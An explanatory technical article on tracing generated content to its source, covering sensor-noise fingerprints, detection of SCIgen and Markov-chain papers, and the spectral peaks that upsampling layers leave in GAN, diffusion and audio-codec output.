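# Tracing Generated Text, Images and Audio to the Technology That Made Them

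## What does it mean to trace content to the technology that made it?

Attribution means naming the system that produced a text, image or recording, using evidence in the item itself. That system, called the generator, may be a short program that fills in a form letter or a neural network with billions of parameters. People want attribution so they can credit a model's makers or follow up misuse. Attribution works only if generators leave traces in their output that nobody put there on purpose.

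### Kinds of generator

The oldest generators follow rules that a person wrote. A template is a sentence with gaps for a program to fill. A grammar is a set of rewriting rules. For example, one rule might replace a sentence with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another might replace a noun phrase with an article and a noun. The program applies the rules until only words remain, choosing at random when several fit.

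An n-gram model counts how often each word follows each run of n − 1 words in a body of text, then generates text by drawing each next word at random in proportion to those counts. It is a kind of Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state (here, the last n − 1 words).

Autoregressive language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, also write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In both cases the probability of a whole text is a product of one factor per token:

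p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The n-gram model looks up each factor in a table and ignores everything before the last n − 1 words, while the language model computes each factor with a neural network that can take in many thousands of earlier tokens.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One learns to turn random numbers into images, and the other learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Only the first is used after training.

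Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. They learn to do this by removing noise that was added to training images. Many diffusion models work on a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and rebuilds it.

Techniques and media do not match one to one. Diffusion can produce both sound and pictures, and *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes diffusion models for text, which fill in a passage in no fixed left-to-right order. A paragraph of fluent prose therefore may not have come from an autoregressive model.

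### Four levels of source

The question "What made this?" can be answered at several levels of detail. An image might come from Juggernaut XL, for example, which is one of ten versions of a single image model that Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026) try to tell apart in *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*.

| Level | Answer for this image | What else fits the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
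| Technique | a diffusion model | Imagen, Midjourney |
| Family | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 |
| Model | Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | RealVis XL, Animagine XL and every other variant of SDXL |
| Variant or checkpoint | Juggernaut XL | other copies of the same file |

The number of possible answers grows very fast towards the bottom of the table. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) puts the number of base models underlying the image field at a few dozen to a few hundred, while open sharing platforms host hundreds of thousands of distinct checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved set of a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

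"Family" can mean a shared technique, a shared architecture or one developer's line of versions, and these groupings don't always match. When Livne and colleagues grouped 27 image generators by the traces in their output, HiDream, which reuses the autoencoder of the Flux models, was grouped with the Flux models, but Flux 1.1 Pro was not. In work on text, "family" usually means a developer's line. "Model" is also used loosely. *Who's Behind the Text* (2026) defines "model authorship attribution" as identifying the source model's family rather than the specific model.

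Most variants come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. Animagine XL is SDXL fine-tuned for anime, and Juggernaut XL is SDXL fine-tuned for photorealism. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune with less computing power. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices, so the model runs on W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 16, B and A together hold under 1% as many numbers as W.

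Distillation is a different operation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and developer and still pick up the teacher's habits, so distillation can make model families harder to tell apart. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to name the source of machine-written texts. The models usually attributed text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible explanation.

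### When a trace counts as a fingerprint

Many regularities in a generator's output don't help identify it. Livne and colleagues want a trace to be stable within a source, meaning that it appears in item after item from one generator, and separable between sources, meaning that it differs from what other generators leave. The third condition, which is easier to break without noticing, is that the trace must not come from the subject matter. If the test images from one generator are mostly cartoons and those from another are mostly food photographs, a classifier can score very well by telling cartoons from food.

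The model case is the digital camera. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a sensor slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough, always by the same proportion. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, gives the standard simplified model of a photograph,

I = I₀(1 + K) + θ

where I₀ is the noise-free image, K is the sensor's own pattern of flaws and θ is other noise. An examiner estimates K from several photographs by a known camera, then checks whether the same pattern runs through a disputed one, after subtracting an estimate of the scene.

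K meets all three conditions rather well. It is stable over the years, and it is random across so many pixels that two sensors are extremely unlikely to match. It is present whatever the camera points at, except in completely dark or overexposed pictures, although strong textures in the scene contaminate the estimate of K. Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009), in *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, tested the method on over a million photographs from 6,896 cameras. By Kirchner's account, the method matched 97.62% of images to the right camera, with a false alarm rate of 2.4 in 100,000.

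Phones have since made this harder. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, found that the fingerprints of phones of the same model share a component, which earlier work traces to the phones' image processing. This component inflates the match between a photograph and the wrong phone. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max on one version of its software, with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, the usual score identified the right phone only 11.2% of the time. Subtracting the average score of the other phones of that model and software version raised the figure to 93.8%. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because each group had at most six phones and 5% is far too many false positives for a court. But the shared component shows that a trace can identify a phone's model without identifying the individual phone. Image generators have the same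 problem, since roughly ten of the 25 models in DRAGON, a standard test collection, use the same SDXL autoencoder.

The analogy to sensor noise fails in two ways. Sensor noise belongs to a physical object, but two copies of a checkpoint are the same generator, so attribution cannot identify whose computer made an image. Users can also change a generator's settings, such as the number of denoising steps. Livne and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fingerprint they measure comes from a model's weights and how much from such settings.

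A more formal definition comes from Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*. Real images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. For a generated sample x, let x* be the nearest point on the manifold of the generator's training data. The artifact is the difference between the two,

a = x − x*

and the fingerprint is what these artifacts consistently look like across the generator's samples. This ties fingerprints to error: a generator whose every image lay on the manifold would have none. The definition seems to suit pictures better than prose. A language model's pet phrase may be perfectly good English, and only its frequency marks the source.

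*Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) reports a small diagnostic on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Simple classifiers identified an image's subject best from CLIP's deep layers and its generator best from the middle layers. The two signals are therefore partly distinct, but leftover information about the subject can still bias the attribution.

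The usual precaution is to give every generator the same prompts, as DRAGON does. Dayal and colleagues also give photographic prompts to anime models and cartoon prompts to photorealistic ones. This is a sensible test because, with fine-tuned variants, it is unclear where subject matter ends and the generator's trace begins. For example, Animagine's makers trained it to produce an anime look, but anyone can ask a different model for anime.

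### Neighbouring questions

Detection determines only whether an item came from a machine or from a person or camera, while attribution identifies the technology that made it. Detection relies on features that machine-made items share and attribution on features that differ among them, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon spotted 97% of fully machine-written texts. When asked which lab's model had written a text, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right 98% of the time for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35% of the time for the other eight labs.

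A watermark is a signal deliberately added to the output so that its source can be recognised later. Watermarking needs the provider's cooperation, and most images in circulation have no watermark. The terms vary between papers. *Modelship Attribution* (Tan, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) calls watermarks "embedded fingerprints" and unintended traces "natural fingerprints", while *Digital image forensics* (Fridrich, 2009) describes sensor noise as in effect an unintentional watermark. It is clearer to use "fingerprint" only for unintended traces.

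Identifying a live system is a separate problem. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) can identify which of 42 language models runs behind an application by sending it as few as eight well-chosen questions. Because the method has to question the system, it can't trace a text that has already been generated.

Finally, "attribution" often means tracing an output to the *training data* behind it. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) presents a way to find the training images that most influenced each denoising step. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) report "attribution decay", meaning that the more images a diffusion model trains on, the less removing any one image or artist changes a given output. They measured the link from an output to its training data, not to its generator.

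### Reading a test result

A closed-set test assumes that the true source is on a known list. The program must pick the most likely candidate from that list, so it names a generator even when given a real photograph. An open-set test also allows the answer "none of these". *IncreFA* (2026) adds two options to the list, one for real images and one for generators that were absent from training. Some systems combine the two settings. *DNA* (2026) first uses an open-set test to identify the generator's family, then a closed-set test to choose among that family's variants. Most tests assume a single source, although Tan and colleagues point out that several generators may have edited the same picture in turn.

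Methods also differ in the access they need. Black-box methods use only the output. White-box methods also use the generator's internals, for instance by running an image through each candidate's autoencoder and measuring how closely the result matches the original. This requires each candidate's model files, which rules out most commercial systems, and computing time grows with the number of candidates. Livne and colleagues timed one such method, AEDR, at 0.27 seconds per image with two candidates and 1.87 seconds with eight. Their own black-box classifier took about 3 milliseconds in both cases. A few methods fall in between, such as DE-FAKE, which needs the prompt that produced the image but not the generator's internals.

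Then there is the accuracy figure, which means nothing without the chance level, the score of random guessing. With two equally common candidates chance is 50%, and with 25 it is 4%. Suppose a method names the right source for 12 items out of 20, or 60%. With two candidates, coin flips do at least that well about a quarter of the time. With 25, the odds of guessing that well are under two in a trillion. A rough way to put such scores on one scale is to ask what share of the distance from chance to perfection a method covers,

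(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0.20 for 60% with two candidates and 0.58 for 60% with 25.

Two results that Livne and colleagues list for older methods show why this matters. LatentTracer, a white-box method, scores 70.3% when choosing between two models, and DE-FAKE scores 62.0% when choosing among 25. On the rescaled measure these become 0.41 and 0.60, so DE-FAKE's result is further above guessing even though its percentage is lower. This still does not rank the two methods, because they were tested on different images.

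The choice of candidates also matters, because closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. The pairwise average for LatentTracer covers 27 of the 28 pairs among eight models. The test's design excluded the remaining pair, two nearly identical versions of Stable Diffusion 2.

Desai and colleagues gave their models no list of candidates, so 1/n does not apply, and the natural comparison is with a program that always names the most common lab. The same comparison is useful whenever a test has more items from some sources than from others. If 60% of the items come from one generator, a program that names it every time scores 60% without examining any of them. The probability that the verdict on one disputed item is right can differ from accuracy on a test, because it also depends on how common each generator is outside the test.

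## Do rule-based and statistical text generators give themselves away?

Anyone can read how the older text generators work and predict what traces they should leave. A grammar-based program repeats phrases that its programmers wrote. A Markov chain repeats the vocabulary and short word sequences of the text it learned from. Both traces are easy to find with the right test, but the usual test for grammar-based text can fail to distinguish a Markov chain's output from the writing it imitates.

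### How SCIgen fills in its sentences

In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo of MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates nonsensical computer-science papers with realistic-looking graphs and citations. According to MIT News, they spent a week or two on it, and their target was outlets that charge steep fees for articles they often don't read. SCIgen grew out of a high-school essay generator at SparkNotes, the study-guide site Krohn had co-founded.

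SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, in which each rule replaces its symbol the same way regardless of the surrounding words. *Text::Scigen*, a repackaged version of the program on MetaCPAN, starts from one symbol, SCIPAPER_LATEX, which stands for the whole paper. In *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, Labbé, Labbé and Portet list seven sentences that can open a SCIgen paper. One begins "Many SCI_PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for", and the program fills SCI_PEOPLE and the later slots at random from lists of suitable terms.

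SCIgen fills the slots in its sentence templates with different words for each paper but leaves the surrounding words unchanged. Each paper needs many sentences and the grammar has a limited number of templates, so two SCIgen papers are likely to share several of them, even if their topics differ.

A toy grammar shows the effect:

```
SENTENCE → Contrary to what many PEOPLE expected, the THING is QUALITY.
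SENTENCE → We ran the THING on a QUALITY THING.
PEOPLE   → engineers | theorists | analysts
THING    → cache | network | compiler
QUALITY  → slow | modular | random
```

Each template has three slots with three fillers each, so the grammar can produce 27 + 27 = 54 sentences. Adding the rule THING → QUALITY THING makes the number infinite, since the program can write "the slow modular random cache" and keep adding adjectives. Mathgen, Nate Eldredge's mathematical offshoot of SCIgen, fills blanks within blanks in this way. But the toy grammar still has only two templates, so an examiner can find its output by searching for "contrary to what many" together with "expected, the" and ignoring the words between them.

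### How a Markov chain picks the next word

An n-gram model is a Markov chain of order n − 1, so a second-order chain chooses each word based on the previous two. Labbé and colleagues give an example from Tony Blair's speeches as British prime minister, which total about 1.5 million words. "Majority of" occurs 246 times and "majority of people" 69 times, so after "majority of" the chain produces "people" with probability 69/246, or about 0.28.

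Take this passage as the source for a second-order chain:

*the network sends the packet to the server and the server sends the packet to the cache and the cache drops the packet*

Most pairs of words leave the chain no choice. "Network sends", for example, is always followed by "the". Only five pairs have more than one continuation:

| Last two words | Possible next words |
| --- | --- |
| the packet | to (2 times in 3), or stop |
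| to the | server, cache |
| the server | and, sends |
| and the | server, cache |
| the cache | and, drops |

Starting from "the network", the chain can write "the network sends the packet to the cache drops the packet". Every run of three words in that sentence occurs in the source, because the chain chose each word from those that followed the same two words there. Runs of four words can be new, and the grammar breaks down at one of these, "to the cache drops".

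### Why one test misses what another catches

Besides searching for skeletons and checking three-word runs, an examiner can compare how often two texts use each word. The word distance in most of this research is

D(A, B) = Σ |F_A(w) − F_B(w)| / (N_A + N_B)

where F_A(w) is the number of times word w occurs in text A, N_A is the length of A, and the sum runs over all words in either text. If the lengths differ, one first scales the longer text's counts down. The distance is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no words in common.

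Here are the three tests on the chain's sentence and on one from the templates, "Contrary to what many engineers expected, the cache is slow":

| Test | Template sentence | Chain sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the first template's skeleton | yes | no |
| Three-word runs found in the network passage | 0 of 8 | 9 of 9 |
| Word distance from the network passage | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The skeleton search misses the chain because all of the chain's phrases come from its source text. The check on three-word runs misses the template sentence, whose phrases come from the grammar's rules. That check is also hard to use in practice because the examiner needs the source text.

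Word distance works well on templates. Two sentences from the first template that differ in three fillers still share seven of their ten words, a distance of 0.30, so the program's outputs form a tight group. The same measure is misleading for the chain, because a long output uses each word about as often as the human-written source does and so has a small word distance from it.

### Finding SCIgen papers

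In *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text*, Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy (2010) tested for a lack of theme and deliberately ignored SCIgen's stock phrases. They scored each paper on how often words from its title and abstract appear in the body, how heavily it relies on its ten most common keywords, and how often words from its reference list appear in the text. A genuine paper tends to score higher because it keeps returning to its subject, while SCIgen fills each slot without regard to the others.

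Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy tested the program on 100 SCIgen papers and 100 papers from the computer-science and mathematics sections of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The program classified each paper by a vote of the three papers with the most similar scores. It misclassified two human papers, including one by the mathematician Peter Scholze with a very short abstract and many formulas. It caught all 100 SCIgen papers, which is a good result, although it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. But lack of theme is a poor way to identify a particular generator, since any generator that drifts off topic would share it. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy also point out that a generator could easily pass the test by favouring words it had already used.

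Labbé and Labbé (2013), in *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature*, used word distance to search for SCIgen papers among published work. Lin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Automated scholarly paper review*, report that they found 85. Nobody knows how many the search missed, so its error rate can't be calculated. Two common alternatives to word distance, cosine and Euclidean distance, failed to group the papers of Ike Antkare, an invented scientist whose 100 SCIgen papers all cite one another.

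The later analysis by Labbé and colleagues helps explain why word distance works. SCIgen used about 1,540 different words per 10,000, compared with about 2,180 in real computer-science papers. A generator of small-business grant proposals used only about 600. SCIgen's sentences were also more uniform in length and shorter, averaging 13.7 words against 17.3. The average distance between SCIgen papers and real ones was 0.62, well beyond the normal range for human authors writing in the same genre and period. Other measures can detect the same regularity. In *Comparing the writing style of real and artificial papers* (2015), Amancio modelled each text as a network and, according to Lin and colleagues, reached at least 89% accuracy.

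Searching for sentence skeletons scales better because a search engine can do it without anyone downloading every paper. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimated that SCIgen wrote 75 of every million computing papers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and quietly removed another 34. The detector's precision was 83.6%, so about one in six flagged papers was a false alarm. Some users had edited the bibliographies to cite genuine papers, presumably to raise someone's citation count, but the search still worked because it relied on the sentences.

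### Telling one grammar from another

The same approach can identify the program that generated a text. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes a system that regularly searches the literature for phrases from particular grammars. By October 2021 it listed 264 SCIgen papers, 11 from Mathgen and 4 from the grant-proposal generator.

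The current phrase lists in the Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* show that some grammars are much easier to identify than others. SCIgen has 257 entries, many of them strange enough to work alone. The most productive, "this may or may not actually hold in reality", finds 109 papers. Mathgen has 5,737 entries, mostly combinations of three phrases, because mathematicians also write phrases like "This is trivial" and only the combination is suspicious. The list for the Dada Engine, a generator of mock postmodernist essays, includes "the Great White Brotherhood", which finds 89 papers, while most of the engine's other phrases find none. Most likely, people wrote those 89 papers about the Brotherhood. Even a phrase typical of a generator is a bad fingerprint if humans use it too.

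Labbé and colleagues also tried word distance on about a dozen papers each from SCIgen, Mathgen and a physics version of SCIgen, plus eight grant proposals, and each program's output formed its own group. This is limited evidence that word distance detects the grammar, because each program's output also covers a different subject. Removing common words such as "the" and "of" from a related comparison made the groups looser, which suggests that subject matter isn't the only cause of the grouping, but a fair test would need two different grammars that produce text on the same subject. Phrase lists largely avoid this problem because their entries come from the programs' own wording.

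### Telling grammars from Markov chains

Labbé and colleagues also included two texts by Obamabot, a Markov chain trained on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses from 2009 to 2013. Word distance grouped both with the five real addresses, as the toy example predicts. A second family of measures, which count shared word sequences, also failed to single them out. A human reader would easily spot a text that begins "God bless the mission at war and faith in america's open to things". By contrast, grammar-made papers have sentences grammatical enough to get past an inattentive reviewer, but a program spots them easily.

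A larger comparison comes from Fahrenberg, Biondi and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts*, who wanted a distance that takes longer phrases into account. For each position in one text, their program finds the best-matching position in the other and scores the mismatch as

(1 − λ)(δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …)

where δ₀ is 0 if the two words at those positions agree and 1 if they don't, δ₁ does the same for the next pair of words, and so on. The program then averages these scores over the text. With λ = 0 only single words count. With λ = 0.95 the fourteenth word of a phrase still carries about half the weight of the first.

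Fahrenberg and colleagues first tried this on 42 genuine papers and eight SCIgen papers. Two of the genuine papers, on the same narrow topic with a shared author, were only 0.23 apart at λ = 0, closer than any two fakes. At λ = 0.95 they were 0.87 apart, further than any two fakes, because the two genuine papers shared a vocabulary but the SCIgen papers also shared phrasing.

In their second experiment, Fahrenberg and colleagues used 97 arXiv papers, 50 SCIgen papers and 50 papers from a Markov chain that generated each word from the previous three. They sorted these with Ward clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. The papers fell into the three expected groups, except for two arXiv papers that formed their own group because conversion from PDF had produced gibberish. They report no error rate, and another common clustering method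 gave inconclusive results on the same papers.

This is the closest these studies come to a test of technique, but the Markov papers may have grouped together because they shared a source and a subject. The chain's source was the 42 papers from the first experiment, all in theoretical computer science and mostly on one specialised area, while the arXiv papers covered robotics, numerical simulation and much else. Ward clustering separated the Markov papers even at λ = 0, where only vocabulary counts, which fits that explanation. The comparison lacked a control that included the chain's source papers. Labbé and colleagues did include the source, and the Markov texts grouped with it, although two texts are too few to establish much.

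One result from the second experiment does seem to reflect the generation technique. At λ = 0, the Markov papers were about as close to one another as the SCIgen papers were, but at λ = 0.95 their distances looked more like those between arXiv papers. This pattern should occur when a Markov chain reshuffles one source, because its outputs share words and short runs but rarely long phrases, while a grammar's outputs share long phrases too. Measuring how fast similarity fades as phrases get longer might separate the two techniques better than any single distance, but Fahrenberg and colleagues did not test this as a classifier.

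### Adding neural text to the comparison

*SynSciPass* (Rosati, 2022) labels passages by whether the tool behind them generated new text, paraphrased or translated. The "generate" class combines 822 passages from SCIgen, which writes from a grammar, with text from the neural language models GPT-2 and BLOOM. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to put grammar-based and neural text in the same class, and it reaches an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 97.4% for that class. The collection also records which model wrote each passage, so someone could use it to test whether a classifier can distinguish the techniques.

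Mosca, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, likewise put 3,000 SCIgen papers alongside papers from GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and Galactica, a language model for science. Their classifiers only label papers "real" or "fake". *Curious Cases of Automatically Generated Text and Detecting Probabilistic Context Free Grammar* considers text from a recurrent neural network, a Markov model and a grammar, but it too deals with detection. It then concentrates on grammars, comparing the structure of individual sentences to find generated fragments inside genuine papers. None of these three works reports how often a program can correctly identify whether a text came from a grammar, a Markov model or a neural network.

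The older tests mostly don't carry over to neural text. A language model has no list of skeletons, and Liyanage, Buscaldi and Nazarenko (2022), in *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text*, say that Cabanac and Labbé's phrase search can detect only grammar-based papers. Checking three-word runs doesn't help when the source is a large part of the internet, which contains most ordinary three-word runs. The theme test should also fail, because a language model can take its own title and abstract into account as it writes. Word frequencies still help, but they vary with a model's settings as well as its type. Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021) found that different ways of sampling the next word leave different flaws in the text.

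Training a classifier on both old and new generators doesn't teach it to recognize machine-made text in general. Rosati's classifier scored 100% on SCIgen passages and 96.3% on BLOOM's. When Rosati removed BLOOM from the training data, the score on BLOOM fell to 28.0%, while SCIgen stayed at 100%. Mosca and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of GPT-3 trained as a detector. It was right on 99.96% of papers from sources it had trained on, but caught only 25.9% of those written by another version of GPT-3 that was not in its training data. BLOOM and these versions of GPT-3 are far weaker than current language models.

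These experiments all use text, so they don't cover rule-based music or procedurally generated images, such as landscapes built from mathematical rules. Some of the reasoning should still apply. For example, a second-order chain trained on melodies can only produce three-note runs that occur in those melodies. But music has far fewer notes than English has words, so many human melodies would also contain only those runs by coincidence.

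## Why do neural networks mark the images and sounds they make?

Most neural generators build a picture or recording by enlarging a much smaller internal representation. This step, called upsampling, tends to leave a faint pattern that repeats at regular intervals determined by the network's architecture. Training affects how strong the pattern is and adds other traces, some of which come from the training images.

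### The first demonstration

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, took the method that examiners use on camera sensors and tried it on GANs. They ran each image X through a denoising filter f, which keeps the scene and smooths away fine detail, then subtracted the result from the original. What remains is the residual,

R = X − f(X)

They assumed that each residual is the sum of two parts,

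R = F + W

where F is the same in every image from that generator and W is everything else the filter failed to remove. The average of N residuals is then

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ = F + (1/N) Σ Wᵢ

Averaging N residuals leaves F unchanged, because F is the same in each one. At any one pixel, W is positive in some images and negative in others, so the W terms mostly cancel. If they are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks by a factor of about √N. With 512 images, it is about 23 times smaller than the noise in a single residual, so a pattern too weak to see in one image can stand out in the average. Anything else that recurs in every image also remains, including traces of a shared subject.

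Marra and colleagues began with two GANs, a CycleGAN that turns pictures of oranges into pictures of apples and a ProGAN that makes pictures of kitchens. As they increased the number of residuals averaged for each GAN from 2 to 512, the average settled into a nearly periodic pattern. They then correlated the residuals of new images with both patterns. Correlations with the wrong GAN's pattern scattered around zero, while those with the right one were clearly higher. The areas under the curve (AUC) were 0.990 and 0.998. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct match scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

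The larger test had 22 sources: nine CycleGANs, six ProGANs, five sets of images from StarGAN and two Nikon cameras. Marra and colleagues estimated each source's fingerprint from 512 images, then assigned another 488 images from each source to the nearest fingerprint. They got 90.3% right, compared with 4.5% by chance.

That result is strong, but the network doesn't account for all of it. One network, with one set of weights, produced all five StarGAN sets by making different changes to pictures of faces. The method confused "male" with "smiling" but separated black, blond and brown hair almost perfectly. Differences in weights can't explain that, so the fingerprints must have captured something about the requested change or the subject. The other GANs also had different subjects, and we can't tell from the test how much that helped the method tell them apart. Still, residuals correlated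 weakly with the fingerprints of other GANs of the same architecture, which suggests the architecture leaves a mark of its own.

### How upsampling creates peaks

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The signal's spectrum shows how strong each wave is, so a regularly repeating pattern appears as a peak.

A common way to upsample is transposed convolution, also called deconvolution. It amounts to inserting zeros between the samples and then filtering the result, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The network learns the weights.

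Take the dullest possible signal, 1, 1, 1, 1. Inserting a zero after each sample gives

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

which is a constant ½ plus a wave that alternates between ½ and −½. The original signal contained no such wave. The inserted zeros created it, at the highest frequency the longer signal can hold.

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, prove the general case in a few lines. Let x have N samples and the spectrum

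X(q) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πiqn/N)

The stretched signal x′ has 2N samples, with x′(2n) = x(n) and zeros elsewhere. Only the even positions contribute to its spectrum, so

X′(q) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πiq(2n)/2N) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πiqn/N)

The right-hand side is the formula for X(q). It repeats whenever q increases by N, because each term is then multiplied by e^(−2πin), which is 1. Since q now runs up to 2N − 1 instead of N − 1, the new spectrum contains two copies of the old one. Upsampling by a factor of k gives k copies.

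The filter is supposed to remove the extra copies. In the example, adding each sample to the one before it, with weights of 1 and 1, gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which removes the false wave. Weights of 1 and 0.9 give 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, which still has a small ripple. Training doesn't force the weights to cancel the wave exactly.

Designers can use a fixed filter instead. Nearest-neighbour upsampling, which repeats each value in the gap beside it, removes more of the extra copies. But Zhang and colleagues note that some still get through, and a filter strong enough to remove them all could blur the picture. Durall and colleagues found spectral distortions from both common designs, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field. They proposed a training penalty for spectra that differ from those of real images.

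Upsampling copies a signal's frequency spectrum, and the copies show up as sharp peaks because signals inside a network usually have an average well above or below zero. Layers add constants, called biases, and a common operation called ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A non-zero average is a spike at zero frequency, which upsampling copies along with everything else. Without that spike, the copies would be faint repeats of the content and hard to notice.

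### From one layer to a whole audio decoder

Suppose the last layer of a music generator receives a signal with 11,025 samples per second and upsamples it by 4. The output has 44,100 samples per second, the rate used on CDs, and can hold frequencies up to half that, or 22,050 Hz. Upsampling repeats the spike at 0 Hz every 11,025 Hz, which adds spikes at 11,025 and 22,050 Hz.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar et al., 2025) gives the general rule. A layer that receives f samples per second and upsamples by a factor of k puts peaks at frequencies n × f, for every whole number n from 0 to k/2. A factor of 8 therefore gives five peaks.

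When layers are stacked, each one copies the peaks left by the layers before it. EnCodec, a network that compresses sound and rebuilds it, has four upsampling layers with factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2. These multiply to 320, so the version with 48,000 samples per second starts from only 150:

| Layer | Factor | Samples per second in | Samples per second out | Spike at zero recurs every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
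| 1 | 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 150 Hz |
| 2 | 5 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 1,200 Hz |
| 3 | 4 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 Hz |
| 4 | 2 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 Hz |

Peaks can occur in EnCodec's output at every multiple of 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz, a total of 161 positions. The calculation uses the upsampling factors and the output rate, but no training data or learned weights. When Afchar and colleagues followed real music through EnCodec's layers, peaks appeared at the predicted frequencies.

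They also tested whether training affects the peaks. They trained another audio codec, DAC, four times with the same configuration: twice on one music collection with different random starting points, and once on each of two other collections. The peaks were in the same places all four times, though their heights differed slightly.

This test was needed because the derivation doesn't cover everything in a real network. For example, it leaves open whether operations like ReLU preserve the peaks and whether shortcuts between layers weaken them. All four networks had the same architecture, so the test shows that the positions are stable but not that other architectures produce different ones. Afchar and colleagues found some evidence that they do. When they trained a simple classifier to recognise each generator, it relied on clearly different frequencies for DAC, EnCodec and the commercial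 generator Suno, but the patterns for some other systems were fuzzy.

The positions of the peaks can't always identify a decoder. One with EnCodec's four factors in reverse order would have the same 161 possible positions, so we could tell the two apart only by the heights of their peaks. Generators that share a decoder also share its peaks. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a collection of tests for generated music, lists MusicGen and MAGNeT among the generators that use EnCodec. It also reports that when an impulse, a single click with equal strength at all frequencies, passes through EnCodec, regular ripples appear in its flat spectrum.

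Weak peaks are easier to measure when their positions are known in advance. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) describes a method that measures how far a speech recording's spectrum rises at each predicted frequency, then subtracts the typical rise at twelve reference points 8 to 40 Hz away. The subtraction helps avoid mistaking an ordinary bump for a decoder's peak.

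### The same pattern in two dimensions

For images, the upsampling layer inserts zeros between rows and columns, so the copies of the spectrum spread along both axes and the peaks form a grid. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at a quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height in a face generated by a GAN that doubles the resolution twice.

*Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of Latent Diffusion, a diffusion model with an autoencoder. Two versions upsample the compressed representation by a factor of 4 to produce the image. The spectra of their images have peaks at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The third version upsamples by 8, and its peaks lie at multiples of 1/8. The two versions that upsample by 4 were trained on different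 images, but their spectra differed only slightly.

The last upsampling step strongly affects the marks a generator leaves, probably because little filtering follows it. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites an experiment by Chandrasegaran and colleagues, who replaced zero insertion in that step of a GAN and largely removed the mismatch with real images at high frequencies. The paper also describes a small upturn at the very end of the spectrum in generators that don't insert zeros in that step. The suggested cause is operations like ReLU, which distort waves and so create new ones at multiples of the original frequency. Since many generators show this upturn, it is more useful for detecting generated images than for identifying which generator made them.

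### GANs and diffusion models compared

*On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) repeated the residual averaging with 1,000 images per generator and took the Fourier transform of each average. The transforms for all the GANs had strong peaks. So did those for Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, which generate a compressed code and decode it with a network trained partly as a GAN. Among the diffusion models, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion had strong peaks, while ADM and DALL·E 2 had much weaker ones.

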